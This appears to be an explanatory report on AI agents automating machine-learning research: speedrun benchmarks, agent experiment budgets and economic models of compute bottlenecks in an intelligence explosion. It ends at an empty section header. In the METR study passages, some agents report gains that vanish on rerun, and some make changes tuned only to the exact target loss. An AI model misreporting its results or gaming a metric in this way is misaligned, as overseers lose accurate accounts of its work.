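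Finally, AI makes ideas easier to generate, which could increase the demand for tests. But if the supply of GPUs is fixed, the number of tests cannot grow, and the researcher can only test new ideas in place of weaker ones. The benefit depends on how well the researcher can tell better ideas from worse ones before testing them. If gains are normally distributed and the researcher forecasts as well as Opus 5.5 did on small tasks, the most promising of 10 ideas would be 1.1 standard deviations better than average, and the most promising of 1,000 would be 2.3 standard deviations better. Generating a hundred times as many ideas would therefore roughly double the gain from each test. The company would probably still run as many experiments as before, because running fewer would leave GPUs idle.

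## What AI agents achieve with an experiment budget

An agent doing research has to choose good ideas, write working code, divide its GPU time among experiments and tell real gains from luck. Giving agents and people the same problem and budget is one way to measure these skills together. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, did this in 2024 with RE-Bench, a set of seven machine learning tasks. Agents did better than human experts on small budgets and worse on large ones. In *TasteVal*, Opus 5.5 later matched the best expert in less than half the GPU-hours, but no attempt had a budget of more than 40 GPU-hours.

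### The expenditure horizon

In July 2026, METR proposed a measure based on this pattern. An agent's *expenditure horizon* is the budget at which humans become more cost-effective than the agent. Below it, the agent makes more progress for the money, and above it, a person does. The budget can include wages, GPU time and the cost of running the language model. If people need c dollars for each 1% of improvement, the horizon is the budget E at which

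agent's gain in percent = E / c

Suppose c is $2,500, so a person spends $2,500 for each 1% gain. An agent that gains 1% for its first $1,000 is ahead of the person. If it has gained only 2% by the time it has spent $5,000, the two are level and the horizon is $5,000.

METR measured horizons on the NanoGPT speedrun, where the goal is to train a 124-million-parameter model to a loss of 3.28 as fast as possible on eight H100s. Between May 2024 and April 2026, 38 contributors set 82 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to under a minute and a half. A training run now takes about 11 GPU-minutes.

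In an earlier note, METR (2026) traced where the ideas behind the first 77 records came from. Techniques that contributors took directly from papers or software sped up training by a factor of 6.7, adapted techniques by a further factor of 3.0, and new inventions by a further factor of 1.6. Most of the borrowing happened early, and about a third of the records since January 2025 came from inventions. An agent that starts from a recent record can therefore gain little by applying well-known methods.

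### What a 1% speed-up costs people

To estimate the cost of human work, METR interviewed two prolific contributors about six of their records. The six had taken 142 hours and made training 9.8% faster in total, which is about 14 hours per 1%. METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the hours behind every record from the code and the discussion around it. These estimates averaged about 10 hours per 1%, but on the six records they were lower than the contributors' own figures, so METR multiplied them by 1.58, which gives about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

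The correction is based on only six records. Its 95% interval runs from 1.07 to 2.62, or about $1,600 to $4,000 per 1%. The true cost could be higher still, because one contributor spent about 500 more hours over the year thinking and talking about ideas. That is 28 hours for each of his 18 records, more than the 24 hours the six records took on average. The estimate also leaves out people who tried but never set a record. However, the cost per 1% stayed about the same while training time fell from three minutes to a minute and a half, so METR's result does not depend much on which recent records it used.

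### Six runs of up to $10,000

METR then let six language models work on their own, starting from record 78, which took 85.56 seconds. Each had 32 H100s and could spend up to about $10,000 over five days. In most runs, experiments accounted for 70–90% of the cost.

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR reran their programs. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Opus 4.8 made it about 1.5% faster, as much as is gained by one or two typical human records. People would have needed about $3,750 to match Opus 4.8's gain, far less than the run's budget.

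Some of the changes were good. GPT-5.5 timed the steps of its training runs, found that data loading was slow, and rewrote it for a gain of 0.4%. Opus 4.8 gained 0.6–0.8% by shortening the training schedule and giving the last stage a larger share of it. Other changes worked only for this exact target loss of 3.28, such as freezing part of the model once the loss was within about 0.001 of it. The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's, and described the changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs".

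The horizons depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work:

| Human cost of a 1% speed-up | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

When that cost rises tenfold, Opus 4.8's horizon rises 120-fold. At the lowest cost, GPT-5.5 is slightly ahead. METR measured the percentage gains directly, so they are more reliable than the dollar figures.

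The agents used far more experiment compute than people did for the same improvement. The two contributors each spent $3,000 to $4,000 on GPUs for all their records, 25 between them. If those records averaged a 1.6% improvement, like the six in the interviews, the contributors spent less than $200 per 1%. Opus 4.8's experiments cost around $5,000 per 1%, roughly 30 times as much, assuming that it spent the whole $10,000. The contributors' figure slightly understates the compute they used, because one of them also had a free GPU. One contributor told METR, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute," whereas the agents were limited by compute rather than ideas.

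METR considers its own set-up inefficient, because constant access to 32 GPUs encouraged the agents to run many experiments. But cheaper experiments would not have changed the result much. Even if they had been free, Opus 4.8's horizon would have been at most $3,750, because the improvements it found gave a total gain of only 1.5%.

Other features of the study could have made the agents look worse or better than they are. Record 78 already included improvements by other AI agents, which probably left fewer easy improvements to find. METR doesn't know whether the companies had trained their models on the contest. It discarded earlier runs that started from record 12 because the models had memorized later records and applied them. It found no sign of this for records after number 78. The study covers only agents working alone, and a person using an agent might do better than a person or an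 agent alone.

### Newer models on the speedrun

METR's *Notes*, a list of its informal research updates, includes no repeat of the July study with newer models up to mid-November 2026, but it also omits the July study itself. The closest evidence comes from Prime Intellect, which trains AI models and builds tools for them. It used another track of the speedrun, in which contestants may change only the optimizer and related settings and try to reach the target loss in the fewest training steps.

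In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), agents based on GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 did about 10,000 runs in two weeks, using 14,000 H200 GPU-hours. That is several times the GPU time METR's two contributors could have bought with what they spent on all 25 of their records. The agents' best result was 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the human record of 2,990. They were good at tuning and combining methods, but they depended on ideas people were publishing at the time. When Prime Intellect required them to propose new ideas, neither agent improved on the baseline.

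The agents also wasted some experiments. They sometimes tested a new optimizer without first adjusting the learning rate, then dropped it when it did badly. They kept adding components and rarely checked whether the old ones still helped. One thorough round of removing components saved about 20 steps, a third of the final lead over the human record, but such rounds made up only 5% of runs.

In August, the company tested 18 models without internet access, each on eight H200s (Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*). They started from a baseline of 3,290 steps, and the best human result had by then reached 2,600:

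| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Fewest steps | Days taken | Share of the gap to the human record closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 | 54% |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 | 39% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 1.1 | 8% |

Two runs of the same model typically differed by about 54 steps after 24 hours, so Fable 5's first-day lead over Opus 5 could be due to chance. Its 170-step lead over Opus 4.8 is much harder to explain by chance. Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model and continued only the most promising one, which makes all the final results look better than a typical run. Fable 5's progress slowed after the first day, when it saved 280 steps. It saved another 284 over the next week or so.

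The ranking barely changed when Prime Intellect compared the models after an equal number of experiments instead of equal time, so the better models learned more from each experiment. Most of the models proposed similar ideas, but the weaker ones often rejected a good idea after a single seed or because of a bug in their own code. The stronger ones repeated borderline results with three seeds and retested failed ideas when the rest of the recipe had changed. In many runs, the agents also found that repeating an experiment with the same seed changed the loss only slightly, which makes paired-seed tests practical.

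Some models saved GPU time by testing an idea in a small simulation first. A DeepSeek model tested one family of optimizers this way and dropped it before any run that needed much GPU time. Kimi K3 used a simulation to find numbers that made one step of the optimizer almost mathematically exact, but when it trained the language model with them, the loss was slightly worse than before.

Fable 5's run took about 1,700 GPU-hours, an eighth of what the two agents had used in May, and reached a much lower step count. Fable 5 may have learned about newer optimizers from its training data, so better research may not account for all of the improvement. None of the models invented a fundamentally new method.

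Whether Fable 5 was cheaper than a person depends on how one values rediscovering known methods. It cut the number of steps by 17%, and its GPUs alone cost about $5,000 at $3 per GPU-hour. By METR's estimates for the main track, importing a known technique takes about two hours per 1%, so a person who could look up the methods might have made the same gain for about $5,000. At METR's standard $2,500 per 1%, it would have cost a person over $40,000. Earlier results were weaker on any measure. Prime Intellect cites NanoGPT-Bench, a test by the company Intology, in which agents with 2.7 days on eight H100s recovered less than a tenth of five months of human progress.

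### Autoresearch and classical tuners

Karpathy's agent, autoresearch, made larger gains with far less compute. Each of its 700 experiments trained a small model for about five minutes on one GPU, so together they took about 58 GPU-hours. The 20 changes it kept reduced the time needed to match GPT-2 from 2.02 hours to 1.80, according to *The Dawn of Autonomous ML*. In another run, the agent kept 15 of 83 changes, according to Garry's List. Tobias Lütke, the head of the software company Shopify, ran autoresearch overnight on a company model and reported a 19% gain from 37 experiments.

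The starting code probably explains most of the difference from METR's results. Karpathy had tuned his code himself, while METR estimates that speedrun contributors had put about 1,650 hours into theirs. Autoresearch clearly saved human time. But nobody gave a person the same code and counted how many experiments an 11% speed-up took, so it is unknown whether the agent needed fewer than a person would.

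Critics told Karpathy that he had rediscovered automated machine learning, in which a conventional program chooses the next experiment. According to Kahn, he replied that one such method, architecture search, was "totally useless by comparison", because his agent could write any code and learn from earlier results. Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, compared the two approaches on Karpathy's own task. Each method had 24 hours of training on one GPU, enough for about 300 five-minute experiments in most cases, and the researchers repeated everything with three seeds. The score is a form of loss, so lower is better:

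| Method | What it could change | Average best score |
|---|---|---|
| Karpathy's starting settings | – | 0.991 |
| Agent with a 27-billion-parameter model | 14 settings | 0.9904 |
| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 |
| Agent with a 27-billion-parameter model | all training code | 0.9814 |
| Agent with Opus 4.6 | all training code | 0.9770 |
| TPE | 14 settings | 0.9768 |
| Hybrid with Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 |

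Ferreira and colleagues conclude that TPE, a form of Bayesian optimization from 2011, beat even the agent with Opus 4.6. But the difference of 0.0002 is about a tenth of the variation between repeated runs of TPE, so the two performed about equally well. The agent could rewrite the code, yet it needed as many experiments as TPE, which uses no knowledge of language models. When it could change only the 14 settings, the agent with the smaller model did worse than random search because it stayed close to its starting settings.

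The hybrid combined a language model with CMA-ES, a classical method that tracks the most promising region of settings and draws candidates from it. In 30% of the experiments, the language model received this information and could replace the candidate with its own. It could draw on knowledge that CMA-ES could only have gained by trial and error, such as which kinds of attention save memory. With Opus 4.6, the hybrid got a better result than TPE from a similar number of experiments. A language model with only 0.8 billion parameters came close, at 0.9744, when it chose just 10% of the experiments. Getting this share right mattered about as much as using a far more capable model, though the researchers tested the 10% version with only two seeds.

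### AlphaEvolve and its successors

Other systems search for better programs. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025), language models write variations of a program, an automatic test scores each one, and the best become the starting points for more variations. AlphaEvolve made one of the basic calculations in training Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which shortened their training by 1%. By Amdahl's law, that calculation must have taken up about 5% of training time. Even 1% of a training run the size of GPT-4.5's would be nearly two million GPU-hours.

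AlphaEvolve could find this improvement without training Gemini repeatedly, because it could time a single calculation and check its output separately. Google DeepMind reports that the system replaced weeks of expert work with days of automated experiments. This saved labour, though the system probably ran many more tests than an engineer would have.

Newer systems of this kind need far fewer tests. FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, used millions of program variations, whereas AlphaEvolve needs thousands. *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) beat one of AlphaEvolve's results after 150 tests, on the problem of fitting 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. It compares each new program with earlier ones and discards near-copies before running them, and it learns during the search which language models propose the best changes. In *AgenticEvolve*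 (2026), agents that could run their own experiments needed between 3 and 26 formal evaluations to match the final results of OpenEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, and did so at lower cost in five of six cases. Both papers' comparisons are with earlier programs, not with people.

In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), AlphaEvolve found good solutions to a mathematical problem sooner with up to 20 parallel threads than with two but, as is usual with parallel search, it needed more calls to the language model to find them.

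### Failures that go unreported

People are more likely to publish a successful search than a failed one. Four of the first 77 speedrun records credit an AI agent alongside a person. One of the agents found a setting that the compiled code had ignored for months without anyone noticing. But METR points out that the teams behind these records did not disclose how much compute they used or how many attempts failed. Lütke and Karpathy also chose to report their own results, and people who got nothing from autoresearch had less reason to write about it.

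The METR and Prime Intellect studies are more informative here because they include runs that achieved little or nothing. They also show that an agent's own account can easily mislead. Without METR's repeat tests, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 would have counted as successes. Human records have a similar bias because they leave out people who gave up. However, ten of the 38 contributors account for 90% of the speed-up, which METR takes as some reassurance that it has not missed a large amount of human work.

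### When each test is expensive

Almost all of these gains came from problems where a test takes little compute. An autoresearch experiment took five GPU-minutes, and Prime Intellect's runs in May averaged about 1.4 GPU-hours. By comparison, Hugging Face's standard test for SmolLM3 took about 300 GPU-hours.

Lange and colleagues also used ShinkaEvolve to improve the rule that spreads work evenly among the parts of a mixture-of-experts model. Each test trained a small model on two billion tokens, which would take roughly one GPU-hour at the speed of Hugging Face's tests and probably took more in practice. Because of the expense, they stopped after 30 rounds, compared with 150 for the circles. The best rule it found still beat a widely used one when they trained a model with 2.7 billion parameters on nearly 30 billion tokens. This is a good sign that agents can find useful changes with few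 experiments, although the search started from the widely used rule and added one term to it.

Changes that agents find on small models may also be less useful on other models. All 20 of Karpathy's changes carried over to a somewhat larger model, but the speedrun's maintainer thought the tuning by METR's agents would help little elsewhere. Karpathy expects AI companies to have many agents tune small models and then test the most promising ideas at increasingly large scales, much as human researchers do now. If the 700 autoresearch experiments had each been as large as Hugging Face's standard test, they would have taken about 210,000 GPU-hours instead of 58. That averages about 10,500 GPU-hours for each of the 20 improvements, so an agent could have saved much more computing time by choosing its experiments well.

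## What economic models say about the limit set by compute

An agent that chooses its experiments well replaces some GPU time with thought. Economists model this substitution with a production function, a formula for how much output a set of inputs yields. In models of AI research, the output Y is the speed of progress in AI software. The inputs are research labour L, which people or AI systems can supply, and experiment compute K. Economists can use the formula to calculate how much progress would speed up if L grew enormously while K stayed the same.

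The Cobb–Douglas function multiplies the two inputs:

Y = L^α × K^(1−α)

The weight α lies between 0 and 1. With α = 0.5, multiplying labour by 100 makes progress 10 times faster, and multiplying it by 10,000 makes progress 100 times faster. More labour always speeds up progress, but each gain takes far more labour than the last.

The constant-elasticity function, or CES, adds a number ρ for how easily one input can replace the other:

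Y = (αL^ρ + (1−α)K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Economists usually convert ρ into the elasticity of substitution:

σ = 1 / (1 − ρ)

If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs will raise its compute per worker by σ%. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and a company can largely do without one of them. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of one limits what the other can contribute. When σ is exactly 1, ρ is 0 and the CES function becomes Cobb–Douglas. When σ is 0, the company needs the inputs in fixed proportions, like lorries and drivers.

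### The ceiling

Suppose that L and K both equal 1 today, so that Y is 1 as well, and that ρ is negative. As labour grows without limit, L^ρ shrinks towards zero and the labour term disappears. With K still at 1, this leaves

maximum speed = (1 − α)^(1/ρ)

For α = 0.5 and ρ = −0.2, the maximum is 0.5^(−5), or 32 times today's speed. The table gives the speed for other values of ρ, again with α = 0.5 and fixed compute:

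| ρ | σ | Twice the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.41 | 10 | 32 | no ceiling |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1.41 | 7.7 | 18 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 1.40 | 6.0 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 1.37 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 4 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.33 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

Small changes in ρ matter so much because ρ determines how quickly the gains from adding labour run out. When ρ is −1, a thousandfold increase in labour cuts the labour term to a thousandth of its value, so adding more gains almost nothing. When ρ is −0.1, the same increase only halves the term, and more labour still helps. Halving ρ from −0.2 to −0.1 doubles the exponent in the formula for the maximum and so squares the maximum, from 32 to 1,024.

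The column for twice the labour shows why ρ is so hard to measure. If a company doubled its research staff, its research would speed up by a factor of about 1.4 whether the ceiling was 4 or there was no ceiling. The ceiling also depends on the weights. For ρ = −0.2, it drops from 32 to 7.6 if compute has a weight of two-thirds instead of a half.

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* used this reasoning to argue that a shortage of compute could stop a software intelligence explosion. Epoch AI knew of no good estimate of σ for AI research, so it used as an example the elasticity between labour and capital in US manufacturing, which a 2014 study by Oberfield and Raval estimated at 0.7. That corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4 and a ceiling of about six. Epoch AI concluded that such an explosion would end before software efficiency had improved tenfold.

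### An attempt to measure σ

A factory is a poor stand-in for an AI company. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, therefore collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, for 27 company-years in all. They estimated each company's staff, wages, research compute and price of compute, then fitted

ln(K / L) = σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + constant

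Compute had become far cheaper relative to wages, and compute per employee had risen by even more. The researchers estimated σ at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, or 0.66 when they allowed for errors in their data. With a σ that high, labour could easily replace compute, and compute would set no ceiling on progress.

Whitfill and Wu then tried a different assumption, that researchers need experiments close in size to the company's largest models. The number of these near-frontier experiments is

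E = x × research compute / training compute of the frontier models

where x is the benefit of testing at smaller scale. If tests with a thousandth of the full compute are good enough, x is 1,000. With E in place of K, the estimate of σ was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The theory does not allow a negative σ, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra labour would achieve nothing without more near-frontier experiments.

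A hypothetical example shows how the same facts can support both results. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, and a company responds by using 400 times as much per employee. This looks like strong substitution, with a σ of 2.6. But if the frontier model also takes 400 times as much compute, each employee still runs the same number of near-frontier experiments, and each experiment costs 40 times as much relative to wages. The company runs as many experiments as before despite the higher price, which is what it would do if labour and experiments were complements.

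The data can't show which assumption is right, partly because Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research compute. They assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warn that their second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The assumption also puts the same figures on both sides of the second regression, which helps explain why it fits so closely (R² = 0.98). The true ratio may be very different. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other R&D compute in 2024 as on final training runs. The error could bias σ if the true ratio changed over the years, but not if it stayed constant.

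The first estimate is not very stable either. With data from 2020 onwards, σ was 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute differently, σ was 0.89, with a standard error of 0.10. They describe all these checks as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1, which makes labour and compute complements. With equal weights, it implies a ceiling of about 325. If σ were one standard error lower, the ceiling would be 14, and if it were one standard error higher, there would be practically no ceiling.

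Whitfill and Wu see points in favour of each version. The first uses better data, but if raw compute were the right input, adding the size of frontier models to the regression should not have changed σ, and it changed σ greatly.

### Arguments for a high ceiling

Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), expects ρ to lie between −0.2 and 0 for AI research, which implies a ceiling of at least 32. Estimates for other parts of the economy range from about −1.2 to −0.15, which imply ceilings of roughly 2 to 100. Davidson gives these estimates little weight because they typically come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude.

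Companies can also reorganize around a new mix of inputs. Studies over longer periods tend to find values of ρ closer to zero, and Davidson cites the economist Charles Jones's hypothesis that firms eventually invent methods that suit the inputs they have plenty of. This may take years in a factory. Davidson thinks fast-thinking AI researchers could do it in days or weeks, although they would still have to wait for experiments to test new methods.

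The economic estimates also count workers without regard to how clever or fast they are. In a survey that Davidson cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. Their median guess was a factor of six. This equals the ceiling from the manufacturing figure, so if both numbers were right, copies of today's best researchers would speed up progress as much as unlimited superintelligence could. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but they make a ceiling of six look low.

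Davidson relies most on judgement when he considers the ceiling directly. He considers what unlimited labour could do with fixed compute, such as running smaller experiments and optimizing every piece of code, and concludes that a ceiling below 10 is implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible. He then works backwards from the ceiling to a range for ρ. This is reasonable when direct measurements are so poor, but it makes his range only as good as his guess about the ceiling. He adds that AI has several routes to improvement, including better tools around a finished model, and that a shortage of compute would have to block all of them.

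A commenter on the forum version of *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* thought that even Davidson had given the formula too much weight. The commenter argued that compute for AI experiments had grown about 100-million-fold in 13 years and research labour perhaps 1,000- to 10,000-fold, so if the two were strong complements, labour would now be the bottleneck and companies would be spending a shrinking share of their budgets on compute. Another participant replied that compute had also become far cheaper relative to wages, so companies would use more of it per worker unless the two were perfect complements.

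Davidson accepted the commenter's argument against the simple formula, but thought it was weaker if the scarce input is near-frontier experiments. If each of these takes 1% of the compute of a frontier run, a company that spends 10% of its R&D compute on final runs can do at most 900 of them for each final run of frontier size. He guessed that the number of possible near-frontier experiments had fallen slightly over the decade, while effective research labour had grown about tenfold. With changes that small, both inputs would still be useful even if ρ were −0.4, and both do appear to be useful.

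The commenter also imagined an AI company with OpenAI's chips but a staff of aliens who think a tenth as fast, and whose best researcher is only as good as OpenAI's median technical employee. The commenter argued that this company would probably progress about a tenth as fast as OpenAI. It would be a strange coincidence if labour mattered that much below the human level and hardly at all above it, so staff who were ten times faster and all as good as the best human should speed up progress by ten times or more. Davidson answered that the aliens might have more compute than they could use, whereas real researchers keep asking for more. But he thought that even the aliens would probably get some use out of extra compute, and he called the thought experiment probably the strongest argument against the version with near-frontier experiments.

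He defined a software intelligence explosion as a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year and without new hardware, and put the chance of one at 10–40%. He thought a ρ of −0.2 would make little difference in the early stages, when total research labour is 10 to 1,000 times the human contribution. This is true at 10 times, where the formula gives progress 2.8 times as fast with ρ = −0.2 and 3.2 times as fast with ρ = 0. But the difference is already large at 1,000 times, where progress would be 10 times as fast with ρ = −0.2 and 32 times as fast with ρ = 0.

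### When ideas get harder to find

A ceiling limits how fast progress can go, but progress can also slow down below the ceiling as researchers use up the easy ideas. Whitfill and Wu combine the two effects in an equation for the quality of algorithms, A:

improvement in A per year = constant × A^φ × Y^λ

Here Y is research effort from the production function. If φ is below 1, each further percentage gain in A takes more effort than the last. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for duplicated work among researchers who work at the same time. Once AI can do all the research, a better A also means more AI researchers on the same chips. Whether progress then keeps accelerating depends on σ:

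| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | φ + λ > 1 |
| Exactly 1 | φ + αλ > 1 |
| Below 1 | φ > 1 |

The last condition is much stricter than the others. When the inputs are complements and compute is fixed, Y cannot rise above its ceiling, so progress could explode only if ideas got easier to find. If they did, progress would explode even with a constant number of human researchers, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

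Forecasters often summarize φ and λ in one number, the return to research:

r = λ / (1 − φ)

The parameter r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. With r = 2, each doubling of effort makes software four times as efficient, so the same chips can run four times as many AI researchers, and progress accelerates. With r = 0.5, efficiency rises by only 41% and progress slows. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) includes a table of published central estimates, among them 0.83 for chess programs, about 1.2 for image recognition and 1.89 for language models. Most of the estimates have ranges that include 1.

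Epoch AI, which produced the figure of 1.89, argues that such estimates overstate how easily an explosion could happen, because AI can multiply only the labour part of research effort. It estimated that companies spend about two-thirds of their research money on compute and one-third on researchers, and used these shares as weights in a Cobb–Douglas function. With compute fixed, doubling the number of AI researchers then raises research effort by only 26% (2^(1/3) = 1.26), and r has to be multiplied by one-third, which reduces 1.89 to 0.63. A second estimate of r, based on the growth of OpenAI's staff and compute, falls from about 0.96 to 0.32. Both results are well below the self-sustaining level of 1, even though a Cobb–Douglas function sets no upper limit on research effort as labour grows.

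The shares are rough estimates, and they equal the weights only if companies divide their money efficiently between researchers and compute. Even with equal weights, though, 1.89 would fall to 0.95.

Davidson also replies that when algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability, so the number of experiments grows along with the number of AI researchers. If the whole gain applied to experiments, the estimates would no longer be cut to a third and would return to 1.89 and 0.96. Forethought thinks returns are comfortably high enough for an explosion if ρ is zero.

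In Whitfill and Wu's second version, better algorithms do not loosen the limit set by compute, because they improve the experiments and the frontier model by the same factor, leaving the ratio between them unchanged. The disagreement is therefore about what companies do with an efficiency gain. A company can run more experiments if it is content to study models of today's ability, but not if it always wants to test near its best model. Epoch AI adds that improvements which work only at large scale may make an explosion less likely, though it considers the net effect unclear.

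### Models from 2026

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* avoids choosing a production function and asks how strongly each step in the loop responds to the one before. Progress accelerates by itself if

return to research × response of research effort to AI ability × response of AI ability to better algorithms > 1

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* sets the first factor at 1, because algorithms and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. It measures ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and estimates the third factor at 6.5. The second factor must then exceed 1 / 6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index has to raise research productivity by about 15%.

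Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8, the index rose by 16 points. In a survey for the Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff reported that AI had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, below the threshold. Reaching 15% per point would have taken roughly a ninefold gain, and even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, according to the paper.

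Other choices of numbers can move this result in either direction. An average over 16 points would not show a recent acceleration. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, it would be 19% per point. The paper also cites estimates of up to tenfold yearly progress in algorithms, which would raise the first factor to 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7%. However, the survey was about people's productivity, and labour is only one input to research. With Epoch AI's weight of a third, a fourfold gain in labour raises research effort by 59%, or 3% per point, which is below even the lower threshold.

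In this framework, a shortage of compute weakens the second factor as AI improves, because better researchers help less and less when they cannot run more experiments. Progress could therefore accelerate for a while and then stop accelerating. METR (2026), in a shorter account of the model, lists data, training compute, the compute that runs AI researchers, and experiments as possible reasons the acceleration would stop, but does not rule out a substantial acceleration.

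Tadepalli models research as a collection of tasks and distinguishes AI's capability, the share of tasks it can do, from its efficiency, the amount of work it does on those tasks per unit of compute. Both have to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit total output. With Tadepalli's baseline elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) of 0.61, unlimited AI labour could raise research output at most 6-fold when AI can do half of the tasks, and about 370-fold when it can do 90%. If only capability improves, the company has to spread the same amount of AI labour over more tasks.

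An explosion requires a return above 1 for improvements in both capability and efficiency. Tadepalli estimates returns of 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of simulations with randomly drawn inputs. He says this is not the probability of an explosion, because the inputs are too uncertain. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs combined.

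Compute in this model means only the chips that run AI researchers. The model leaves out the compute used for experiments, which Tadepalli calls a critical limitation. This omission probably makes an explosion look more likely. He calculates the efficiency return by dividing the growth of efficiency by the growth of research staff, which is about 2.4-fold a year. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's staff and compute together grew about 3.2-fold a year. Using that figure instead would lower the return from 1.07 to 0.8, before any reduction for compute that stops growing.

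Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, make the opposite simplifying assumption, that compute alone limits algorithmic progress and that more labour, human or artificial, would not help. This rules out a software intelligence explosion, and they note that their forecast holds only as long as the assumption is a good approximation. Neither forecast is evidence about how much compute limits progress, because each assumes an answer.

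Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, adds the length of the development cycle. In his model, improvements amplify themselves if

R = share of the gain that reaches the next system × gain in research productivity / rate at which progress gets harder

is above 1. More compute makes progress faster but does not by itself change R, so fast progress is no proof that AI is driving it. Even with unlimited research speed, a gain can grow by at most a factor of R per cycle. If R is 1.5 and a new system takes three months, that is about fivefold a year (1.5⁴). Shortening the cycle to one month would raise it to about 130-fold. Burtsev's scenarios illustrate the mechanism and do not forecast dates, since nobody has measured R.

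### Experiments on research budgets

Several of these researchers want to estimate σ with controlled experiments instead of guessing it. Epoch AI proposes giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they discover. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that AI companies randomly vary both the labour and the experiment compute of their teams, but notes that this would be expensive. A cheaper version would use AI labour instead of human labour. The cheapest option would be a survey asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

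There is no published evidence that anyone has run such a trial. Whitfill and Wu wrote in 2025 that they planned randomized trials to measure σ. In September 2026, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which both co-authored, still listed field experiments inside AI companies as future work and called the existing evidence on σ inconclusive.

A trial that only doubled a team's labour would probably not show whether compute puts a ceiling on the speed-up. With equal weights on labour and compute, twice the labour gives a speed-up of 1.37 if the ceiling is 4 and 1.41 if there is none. If the output of otherwise similar teams varies by about 30%, telling these apart would take about 1,600 teams in each group, by the sample-size formula for comparing two groups. With a hundred times the labour, the predicted speed-ups are 3.3 and 10, and a few teams per group would be enough. A company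 could not multiply its human researchers by a hundred for an experiment, but it could multiply AI researchers that much if it kept the GPUs that run them separate from the GPUs for their experiments.

Jaffe and Sherburn's inconclusive test of longer thinking in Opus 5.0 was a small step in this direction. A full trial would also need to vary the compute budget and the size of the models, because the two versions of Whitfill and Wu's analysis differ on whether larger models need larger experiments. Only a company with frontier-scale compute could test that directly.

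## What faster progress inside AI companies shows about experiment compute

Since late 2025, AI companies have in effect been running an uncontrolled experiment on their research inputs. AI now writes most of their researchers' code, and their supply of chips keeps growing. If research has sped up, comparing the speed-up with the growth of each input gives a rough idea of how much labour and compute contributed.

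### METR's assessment of Anthropic

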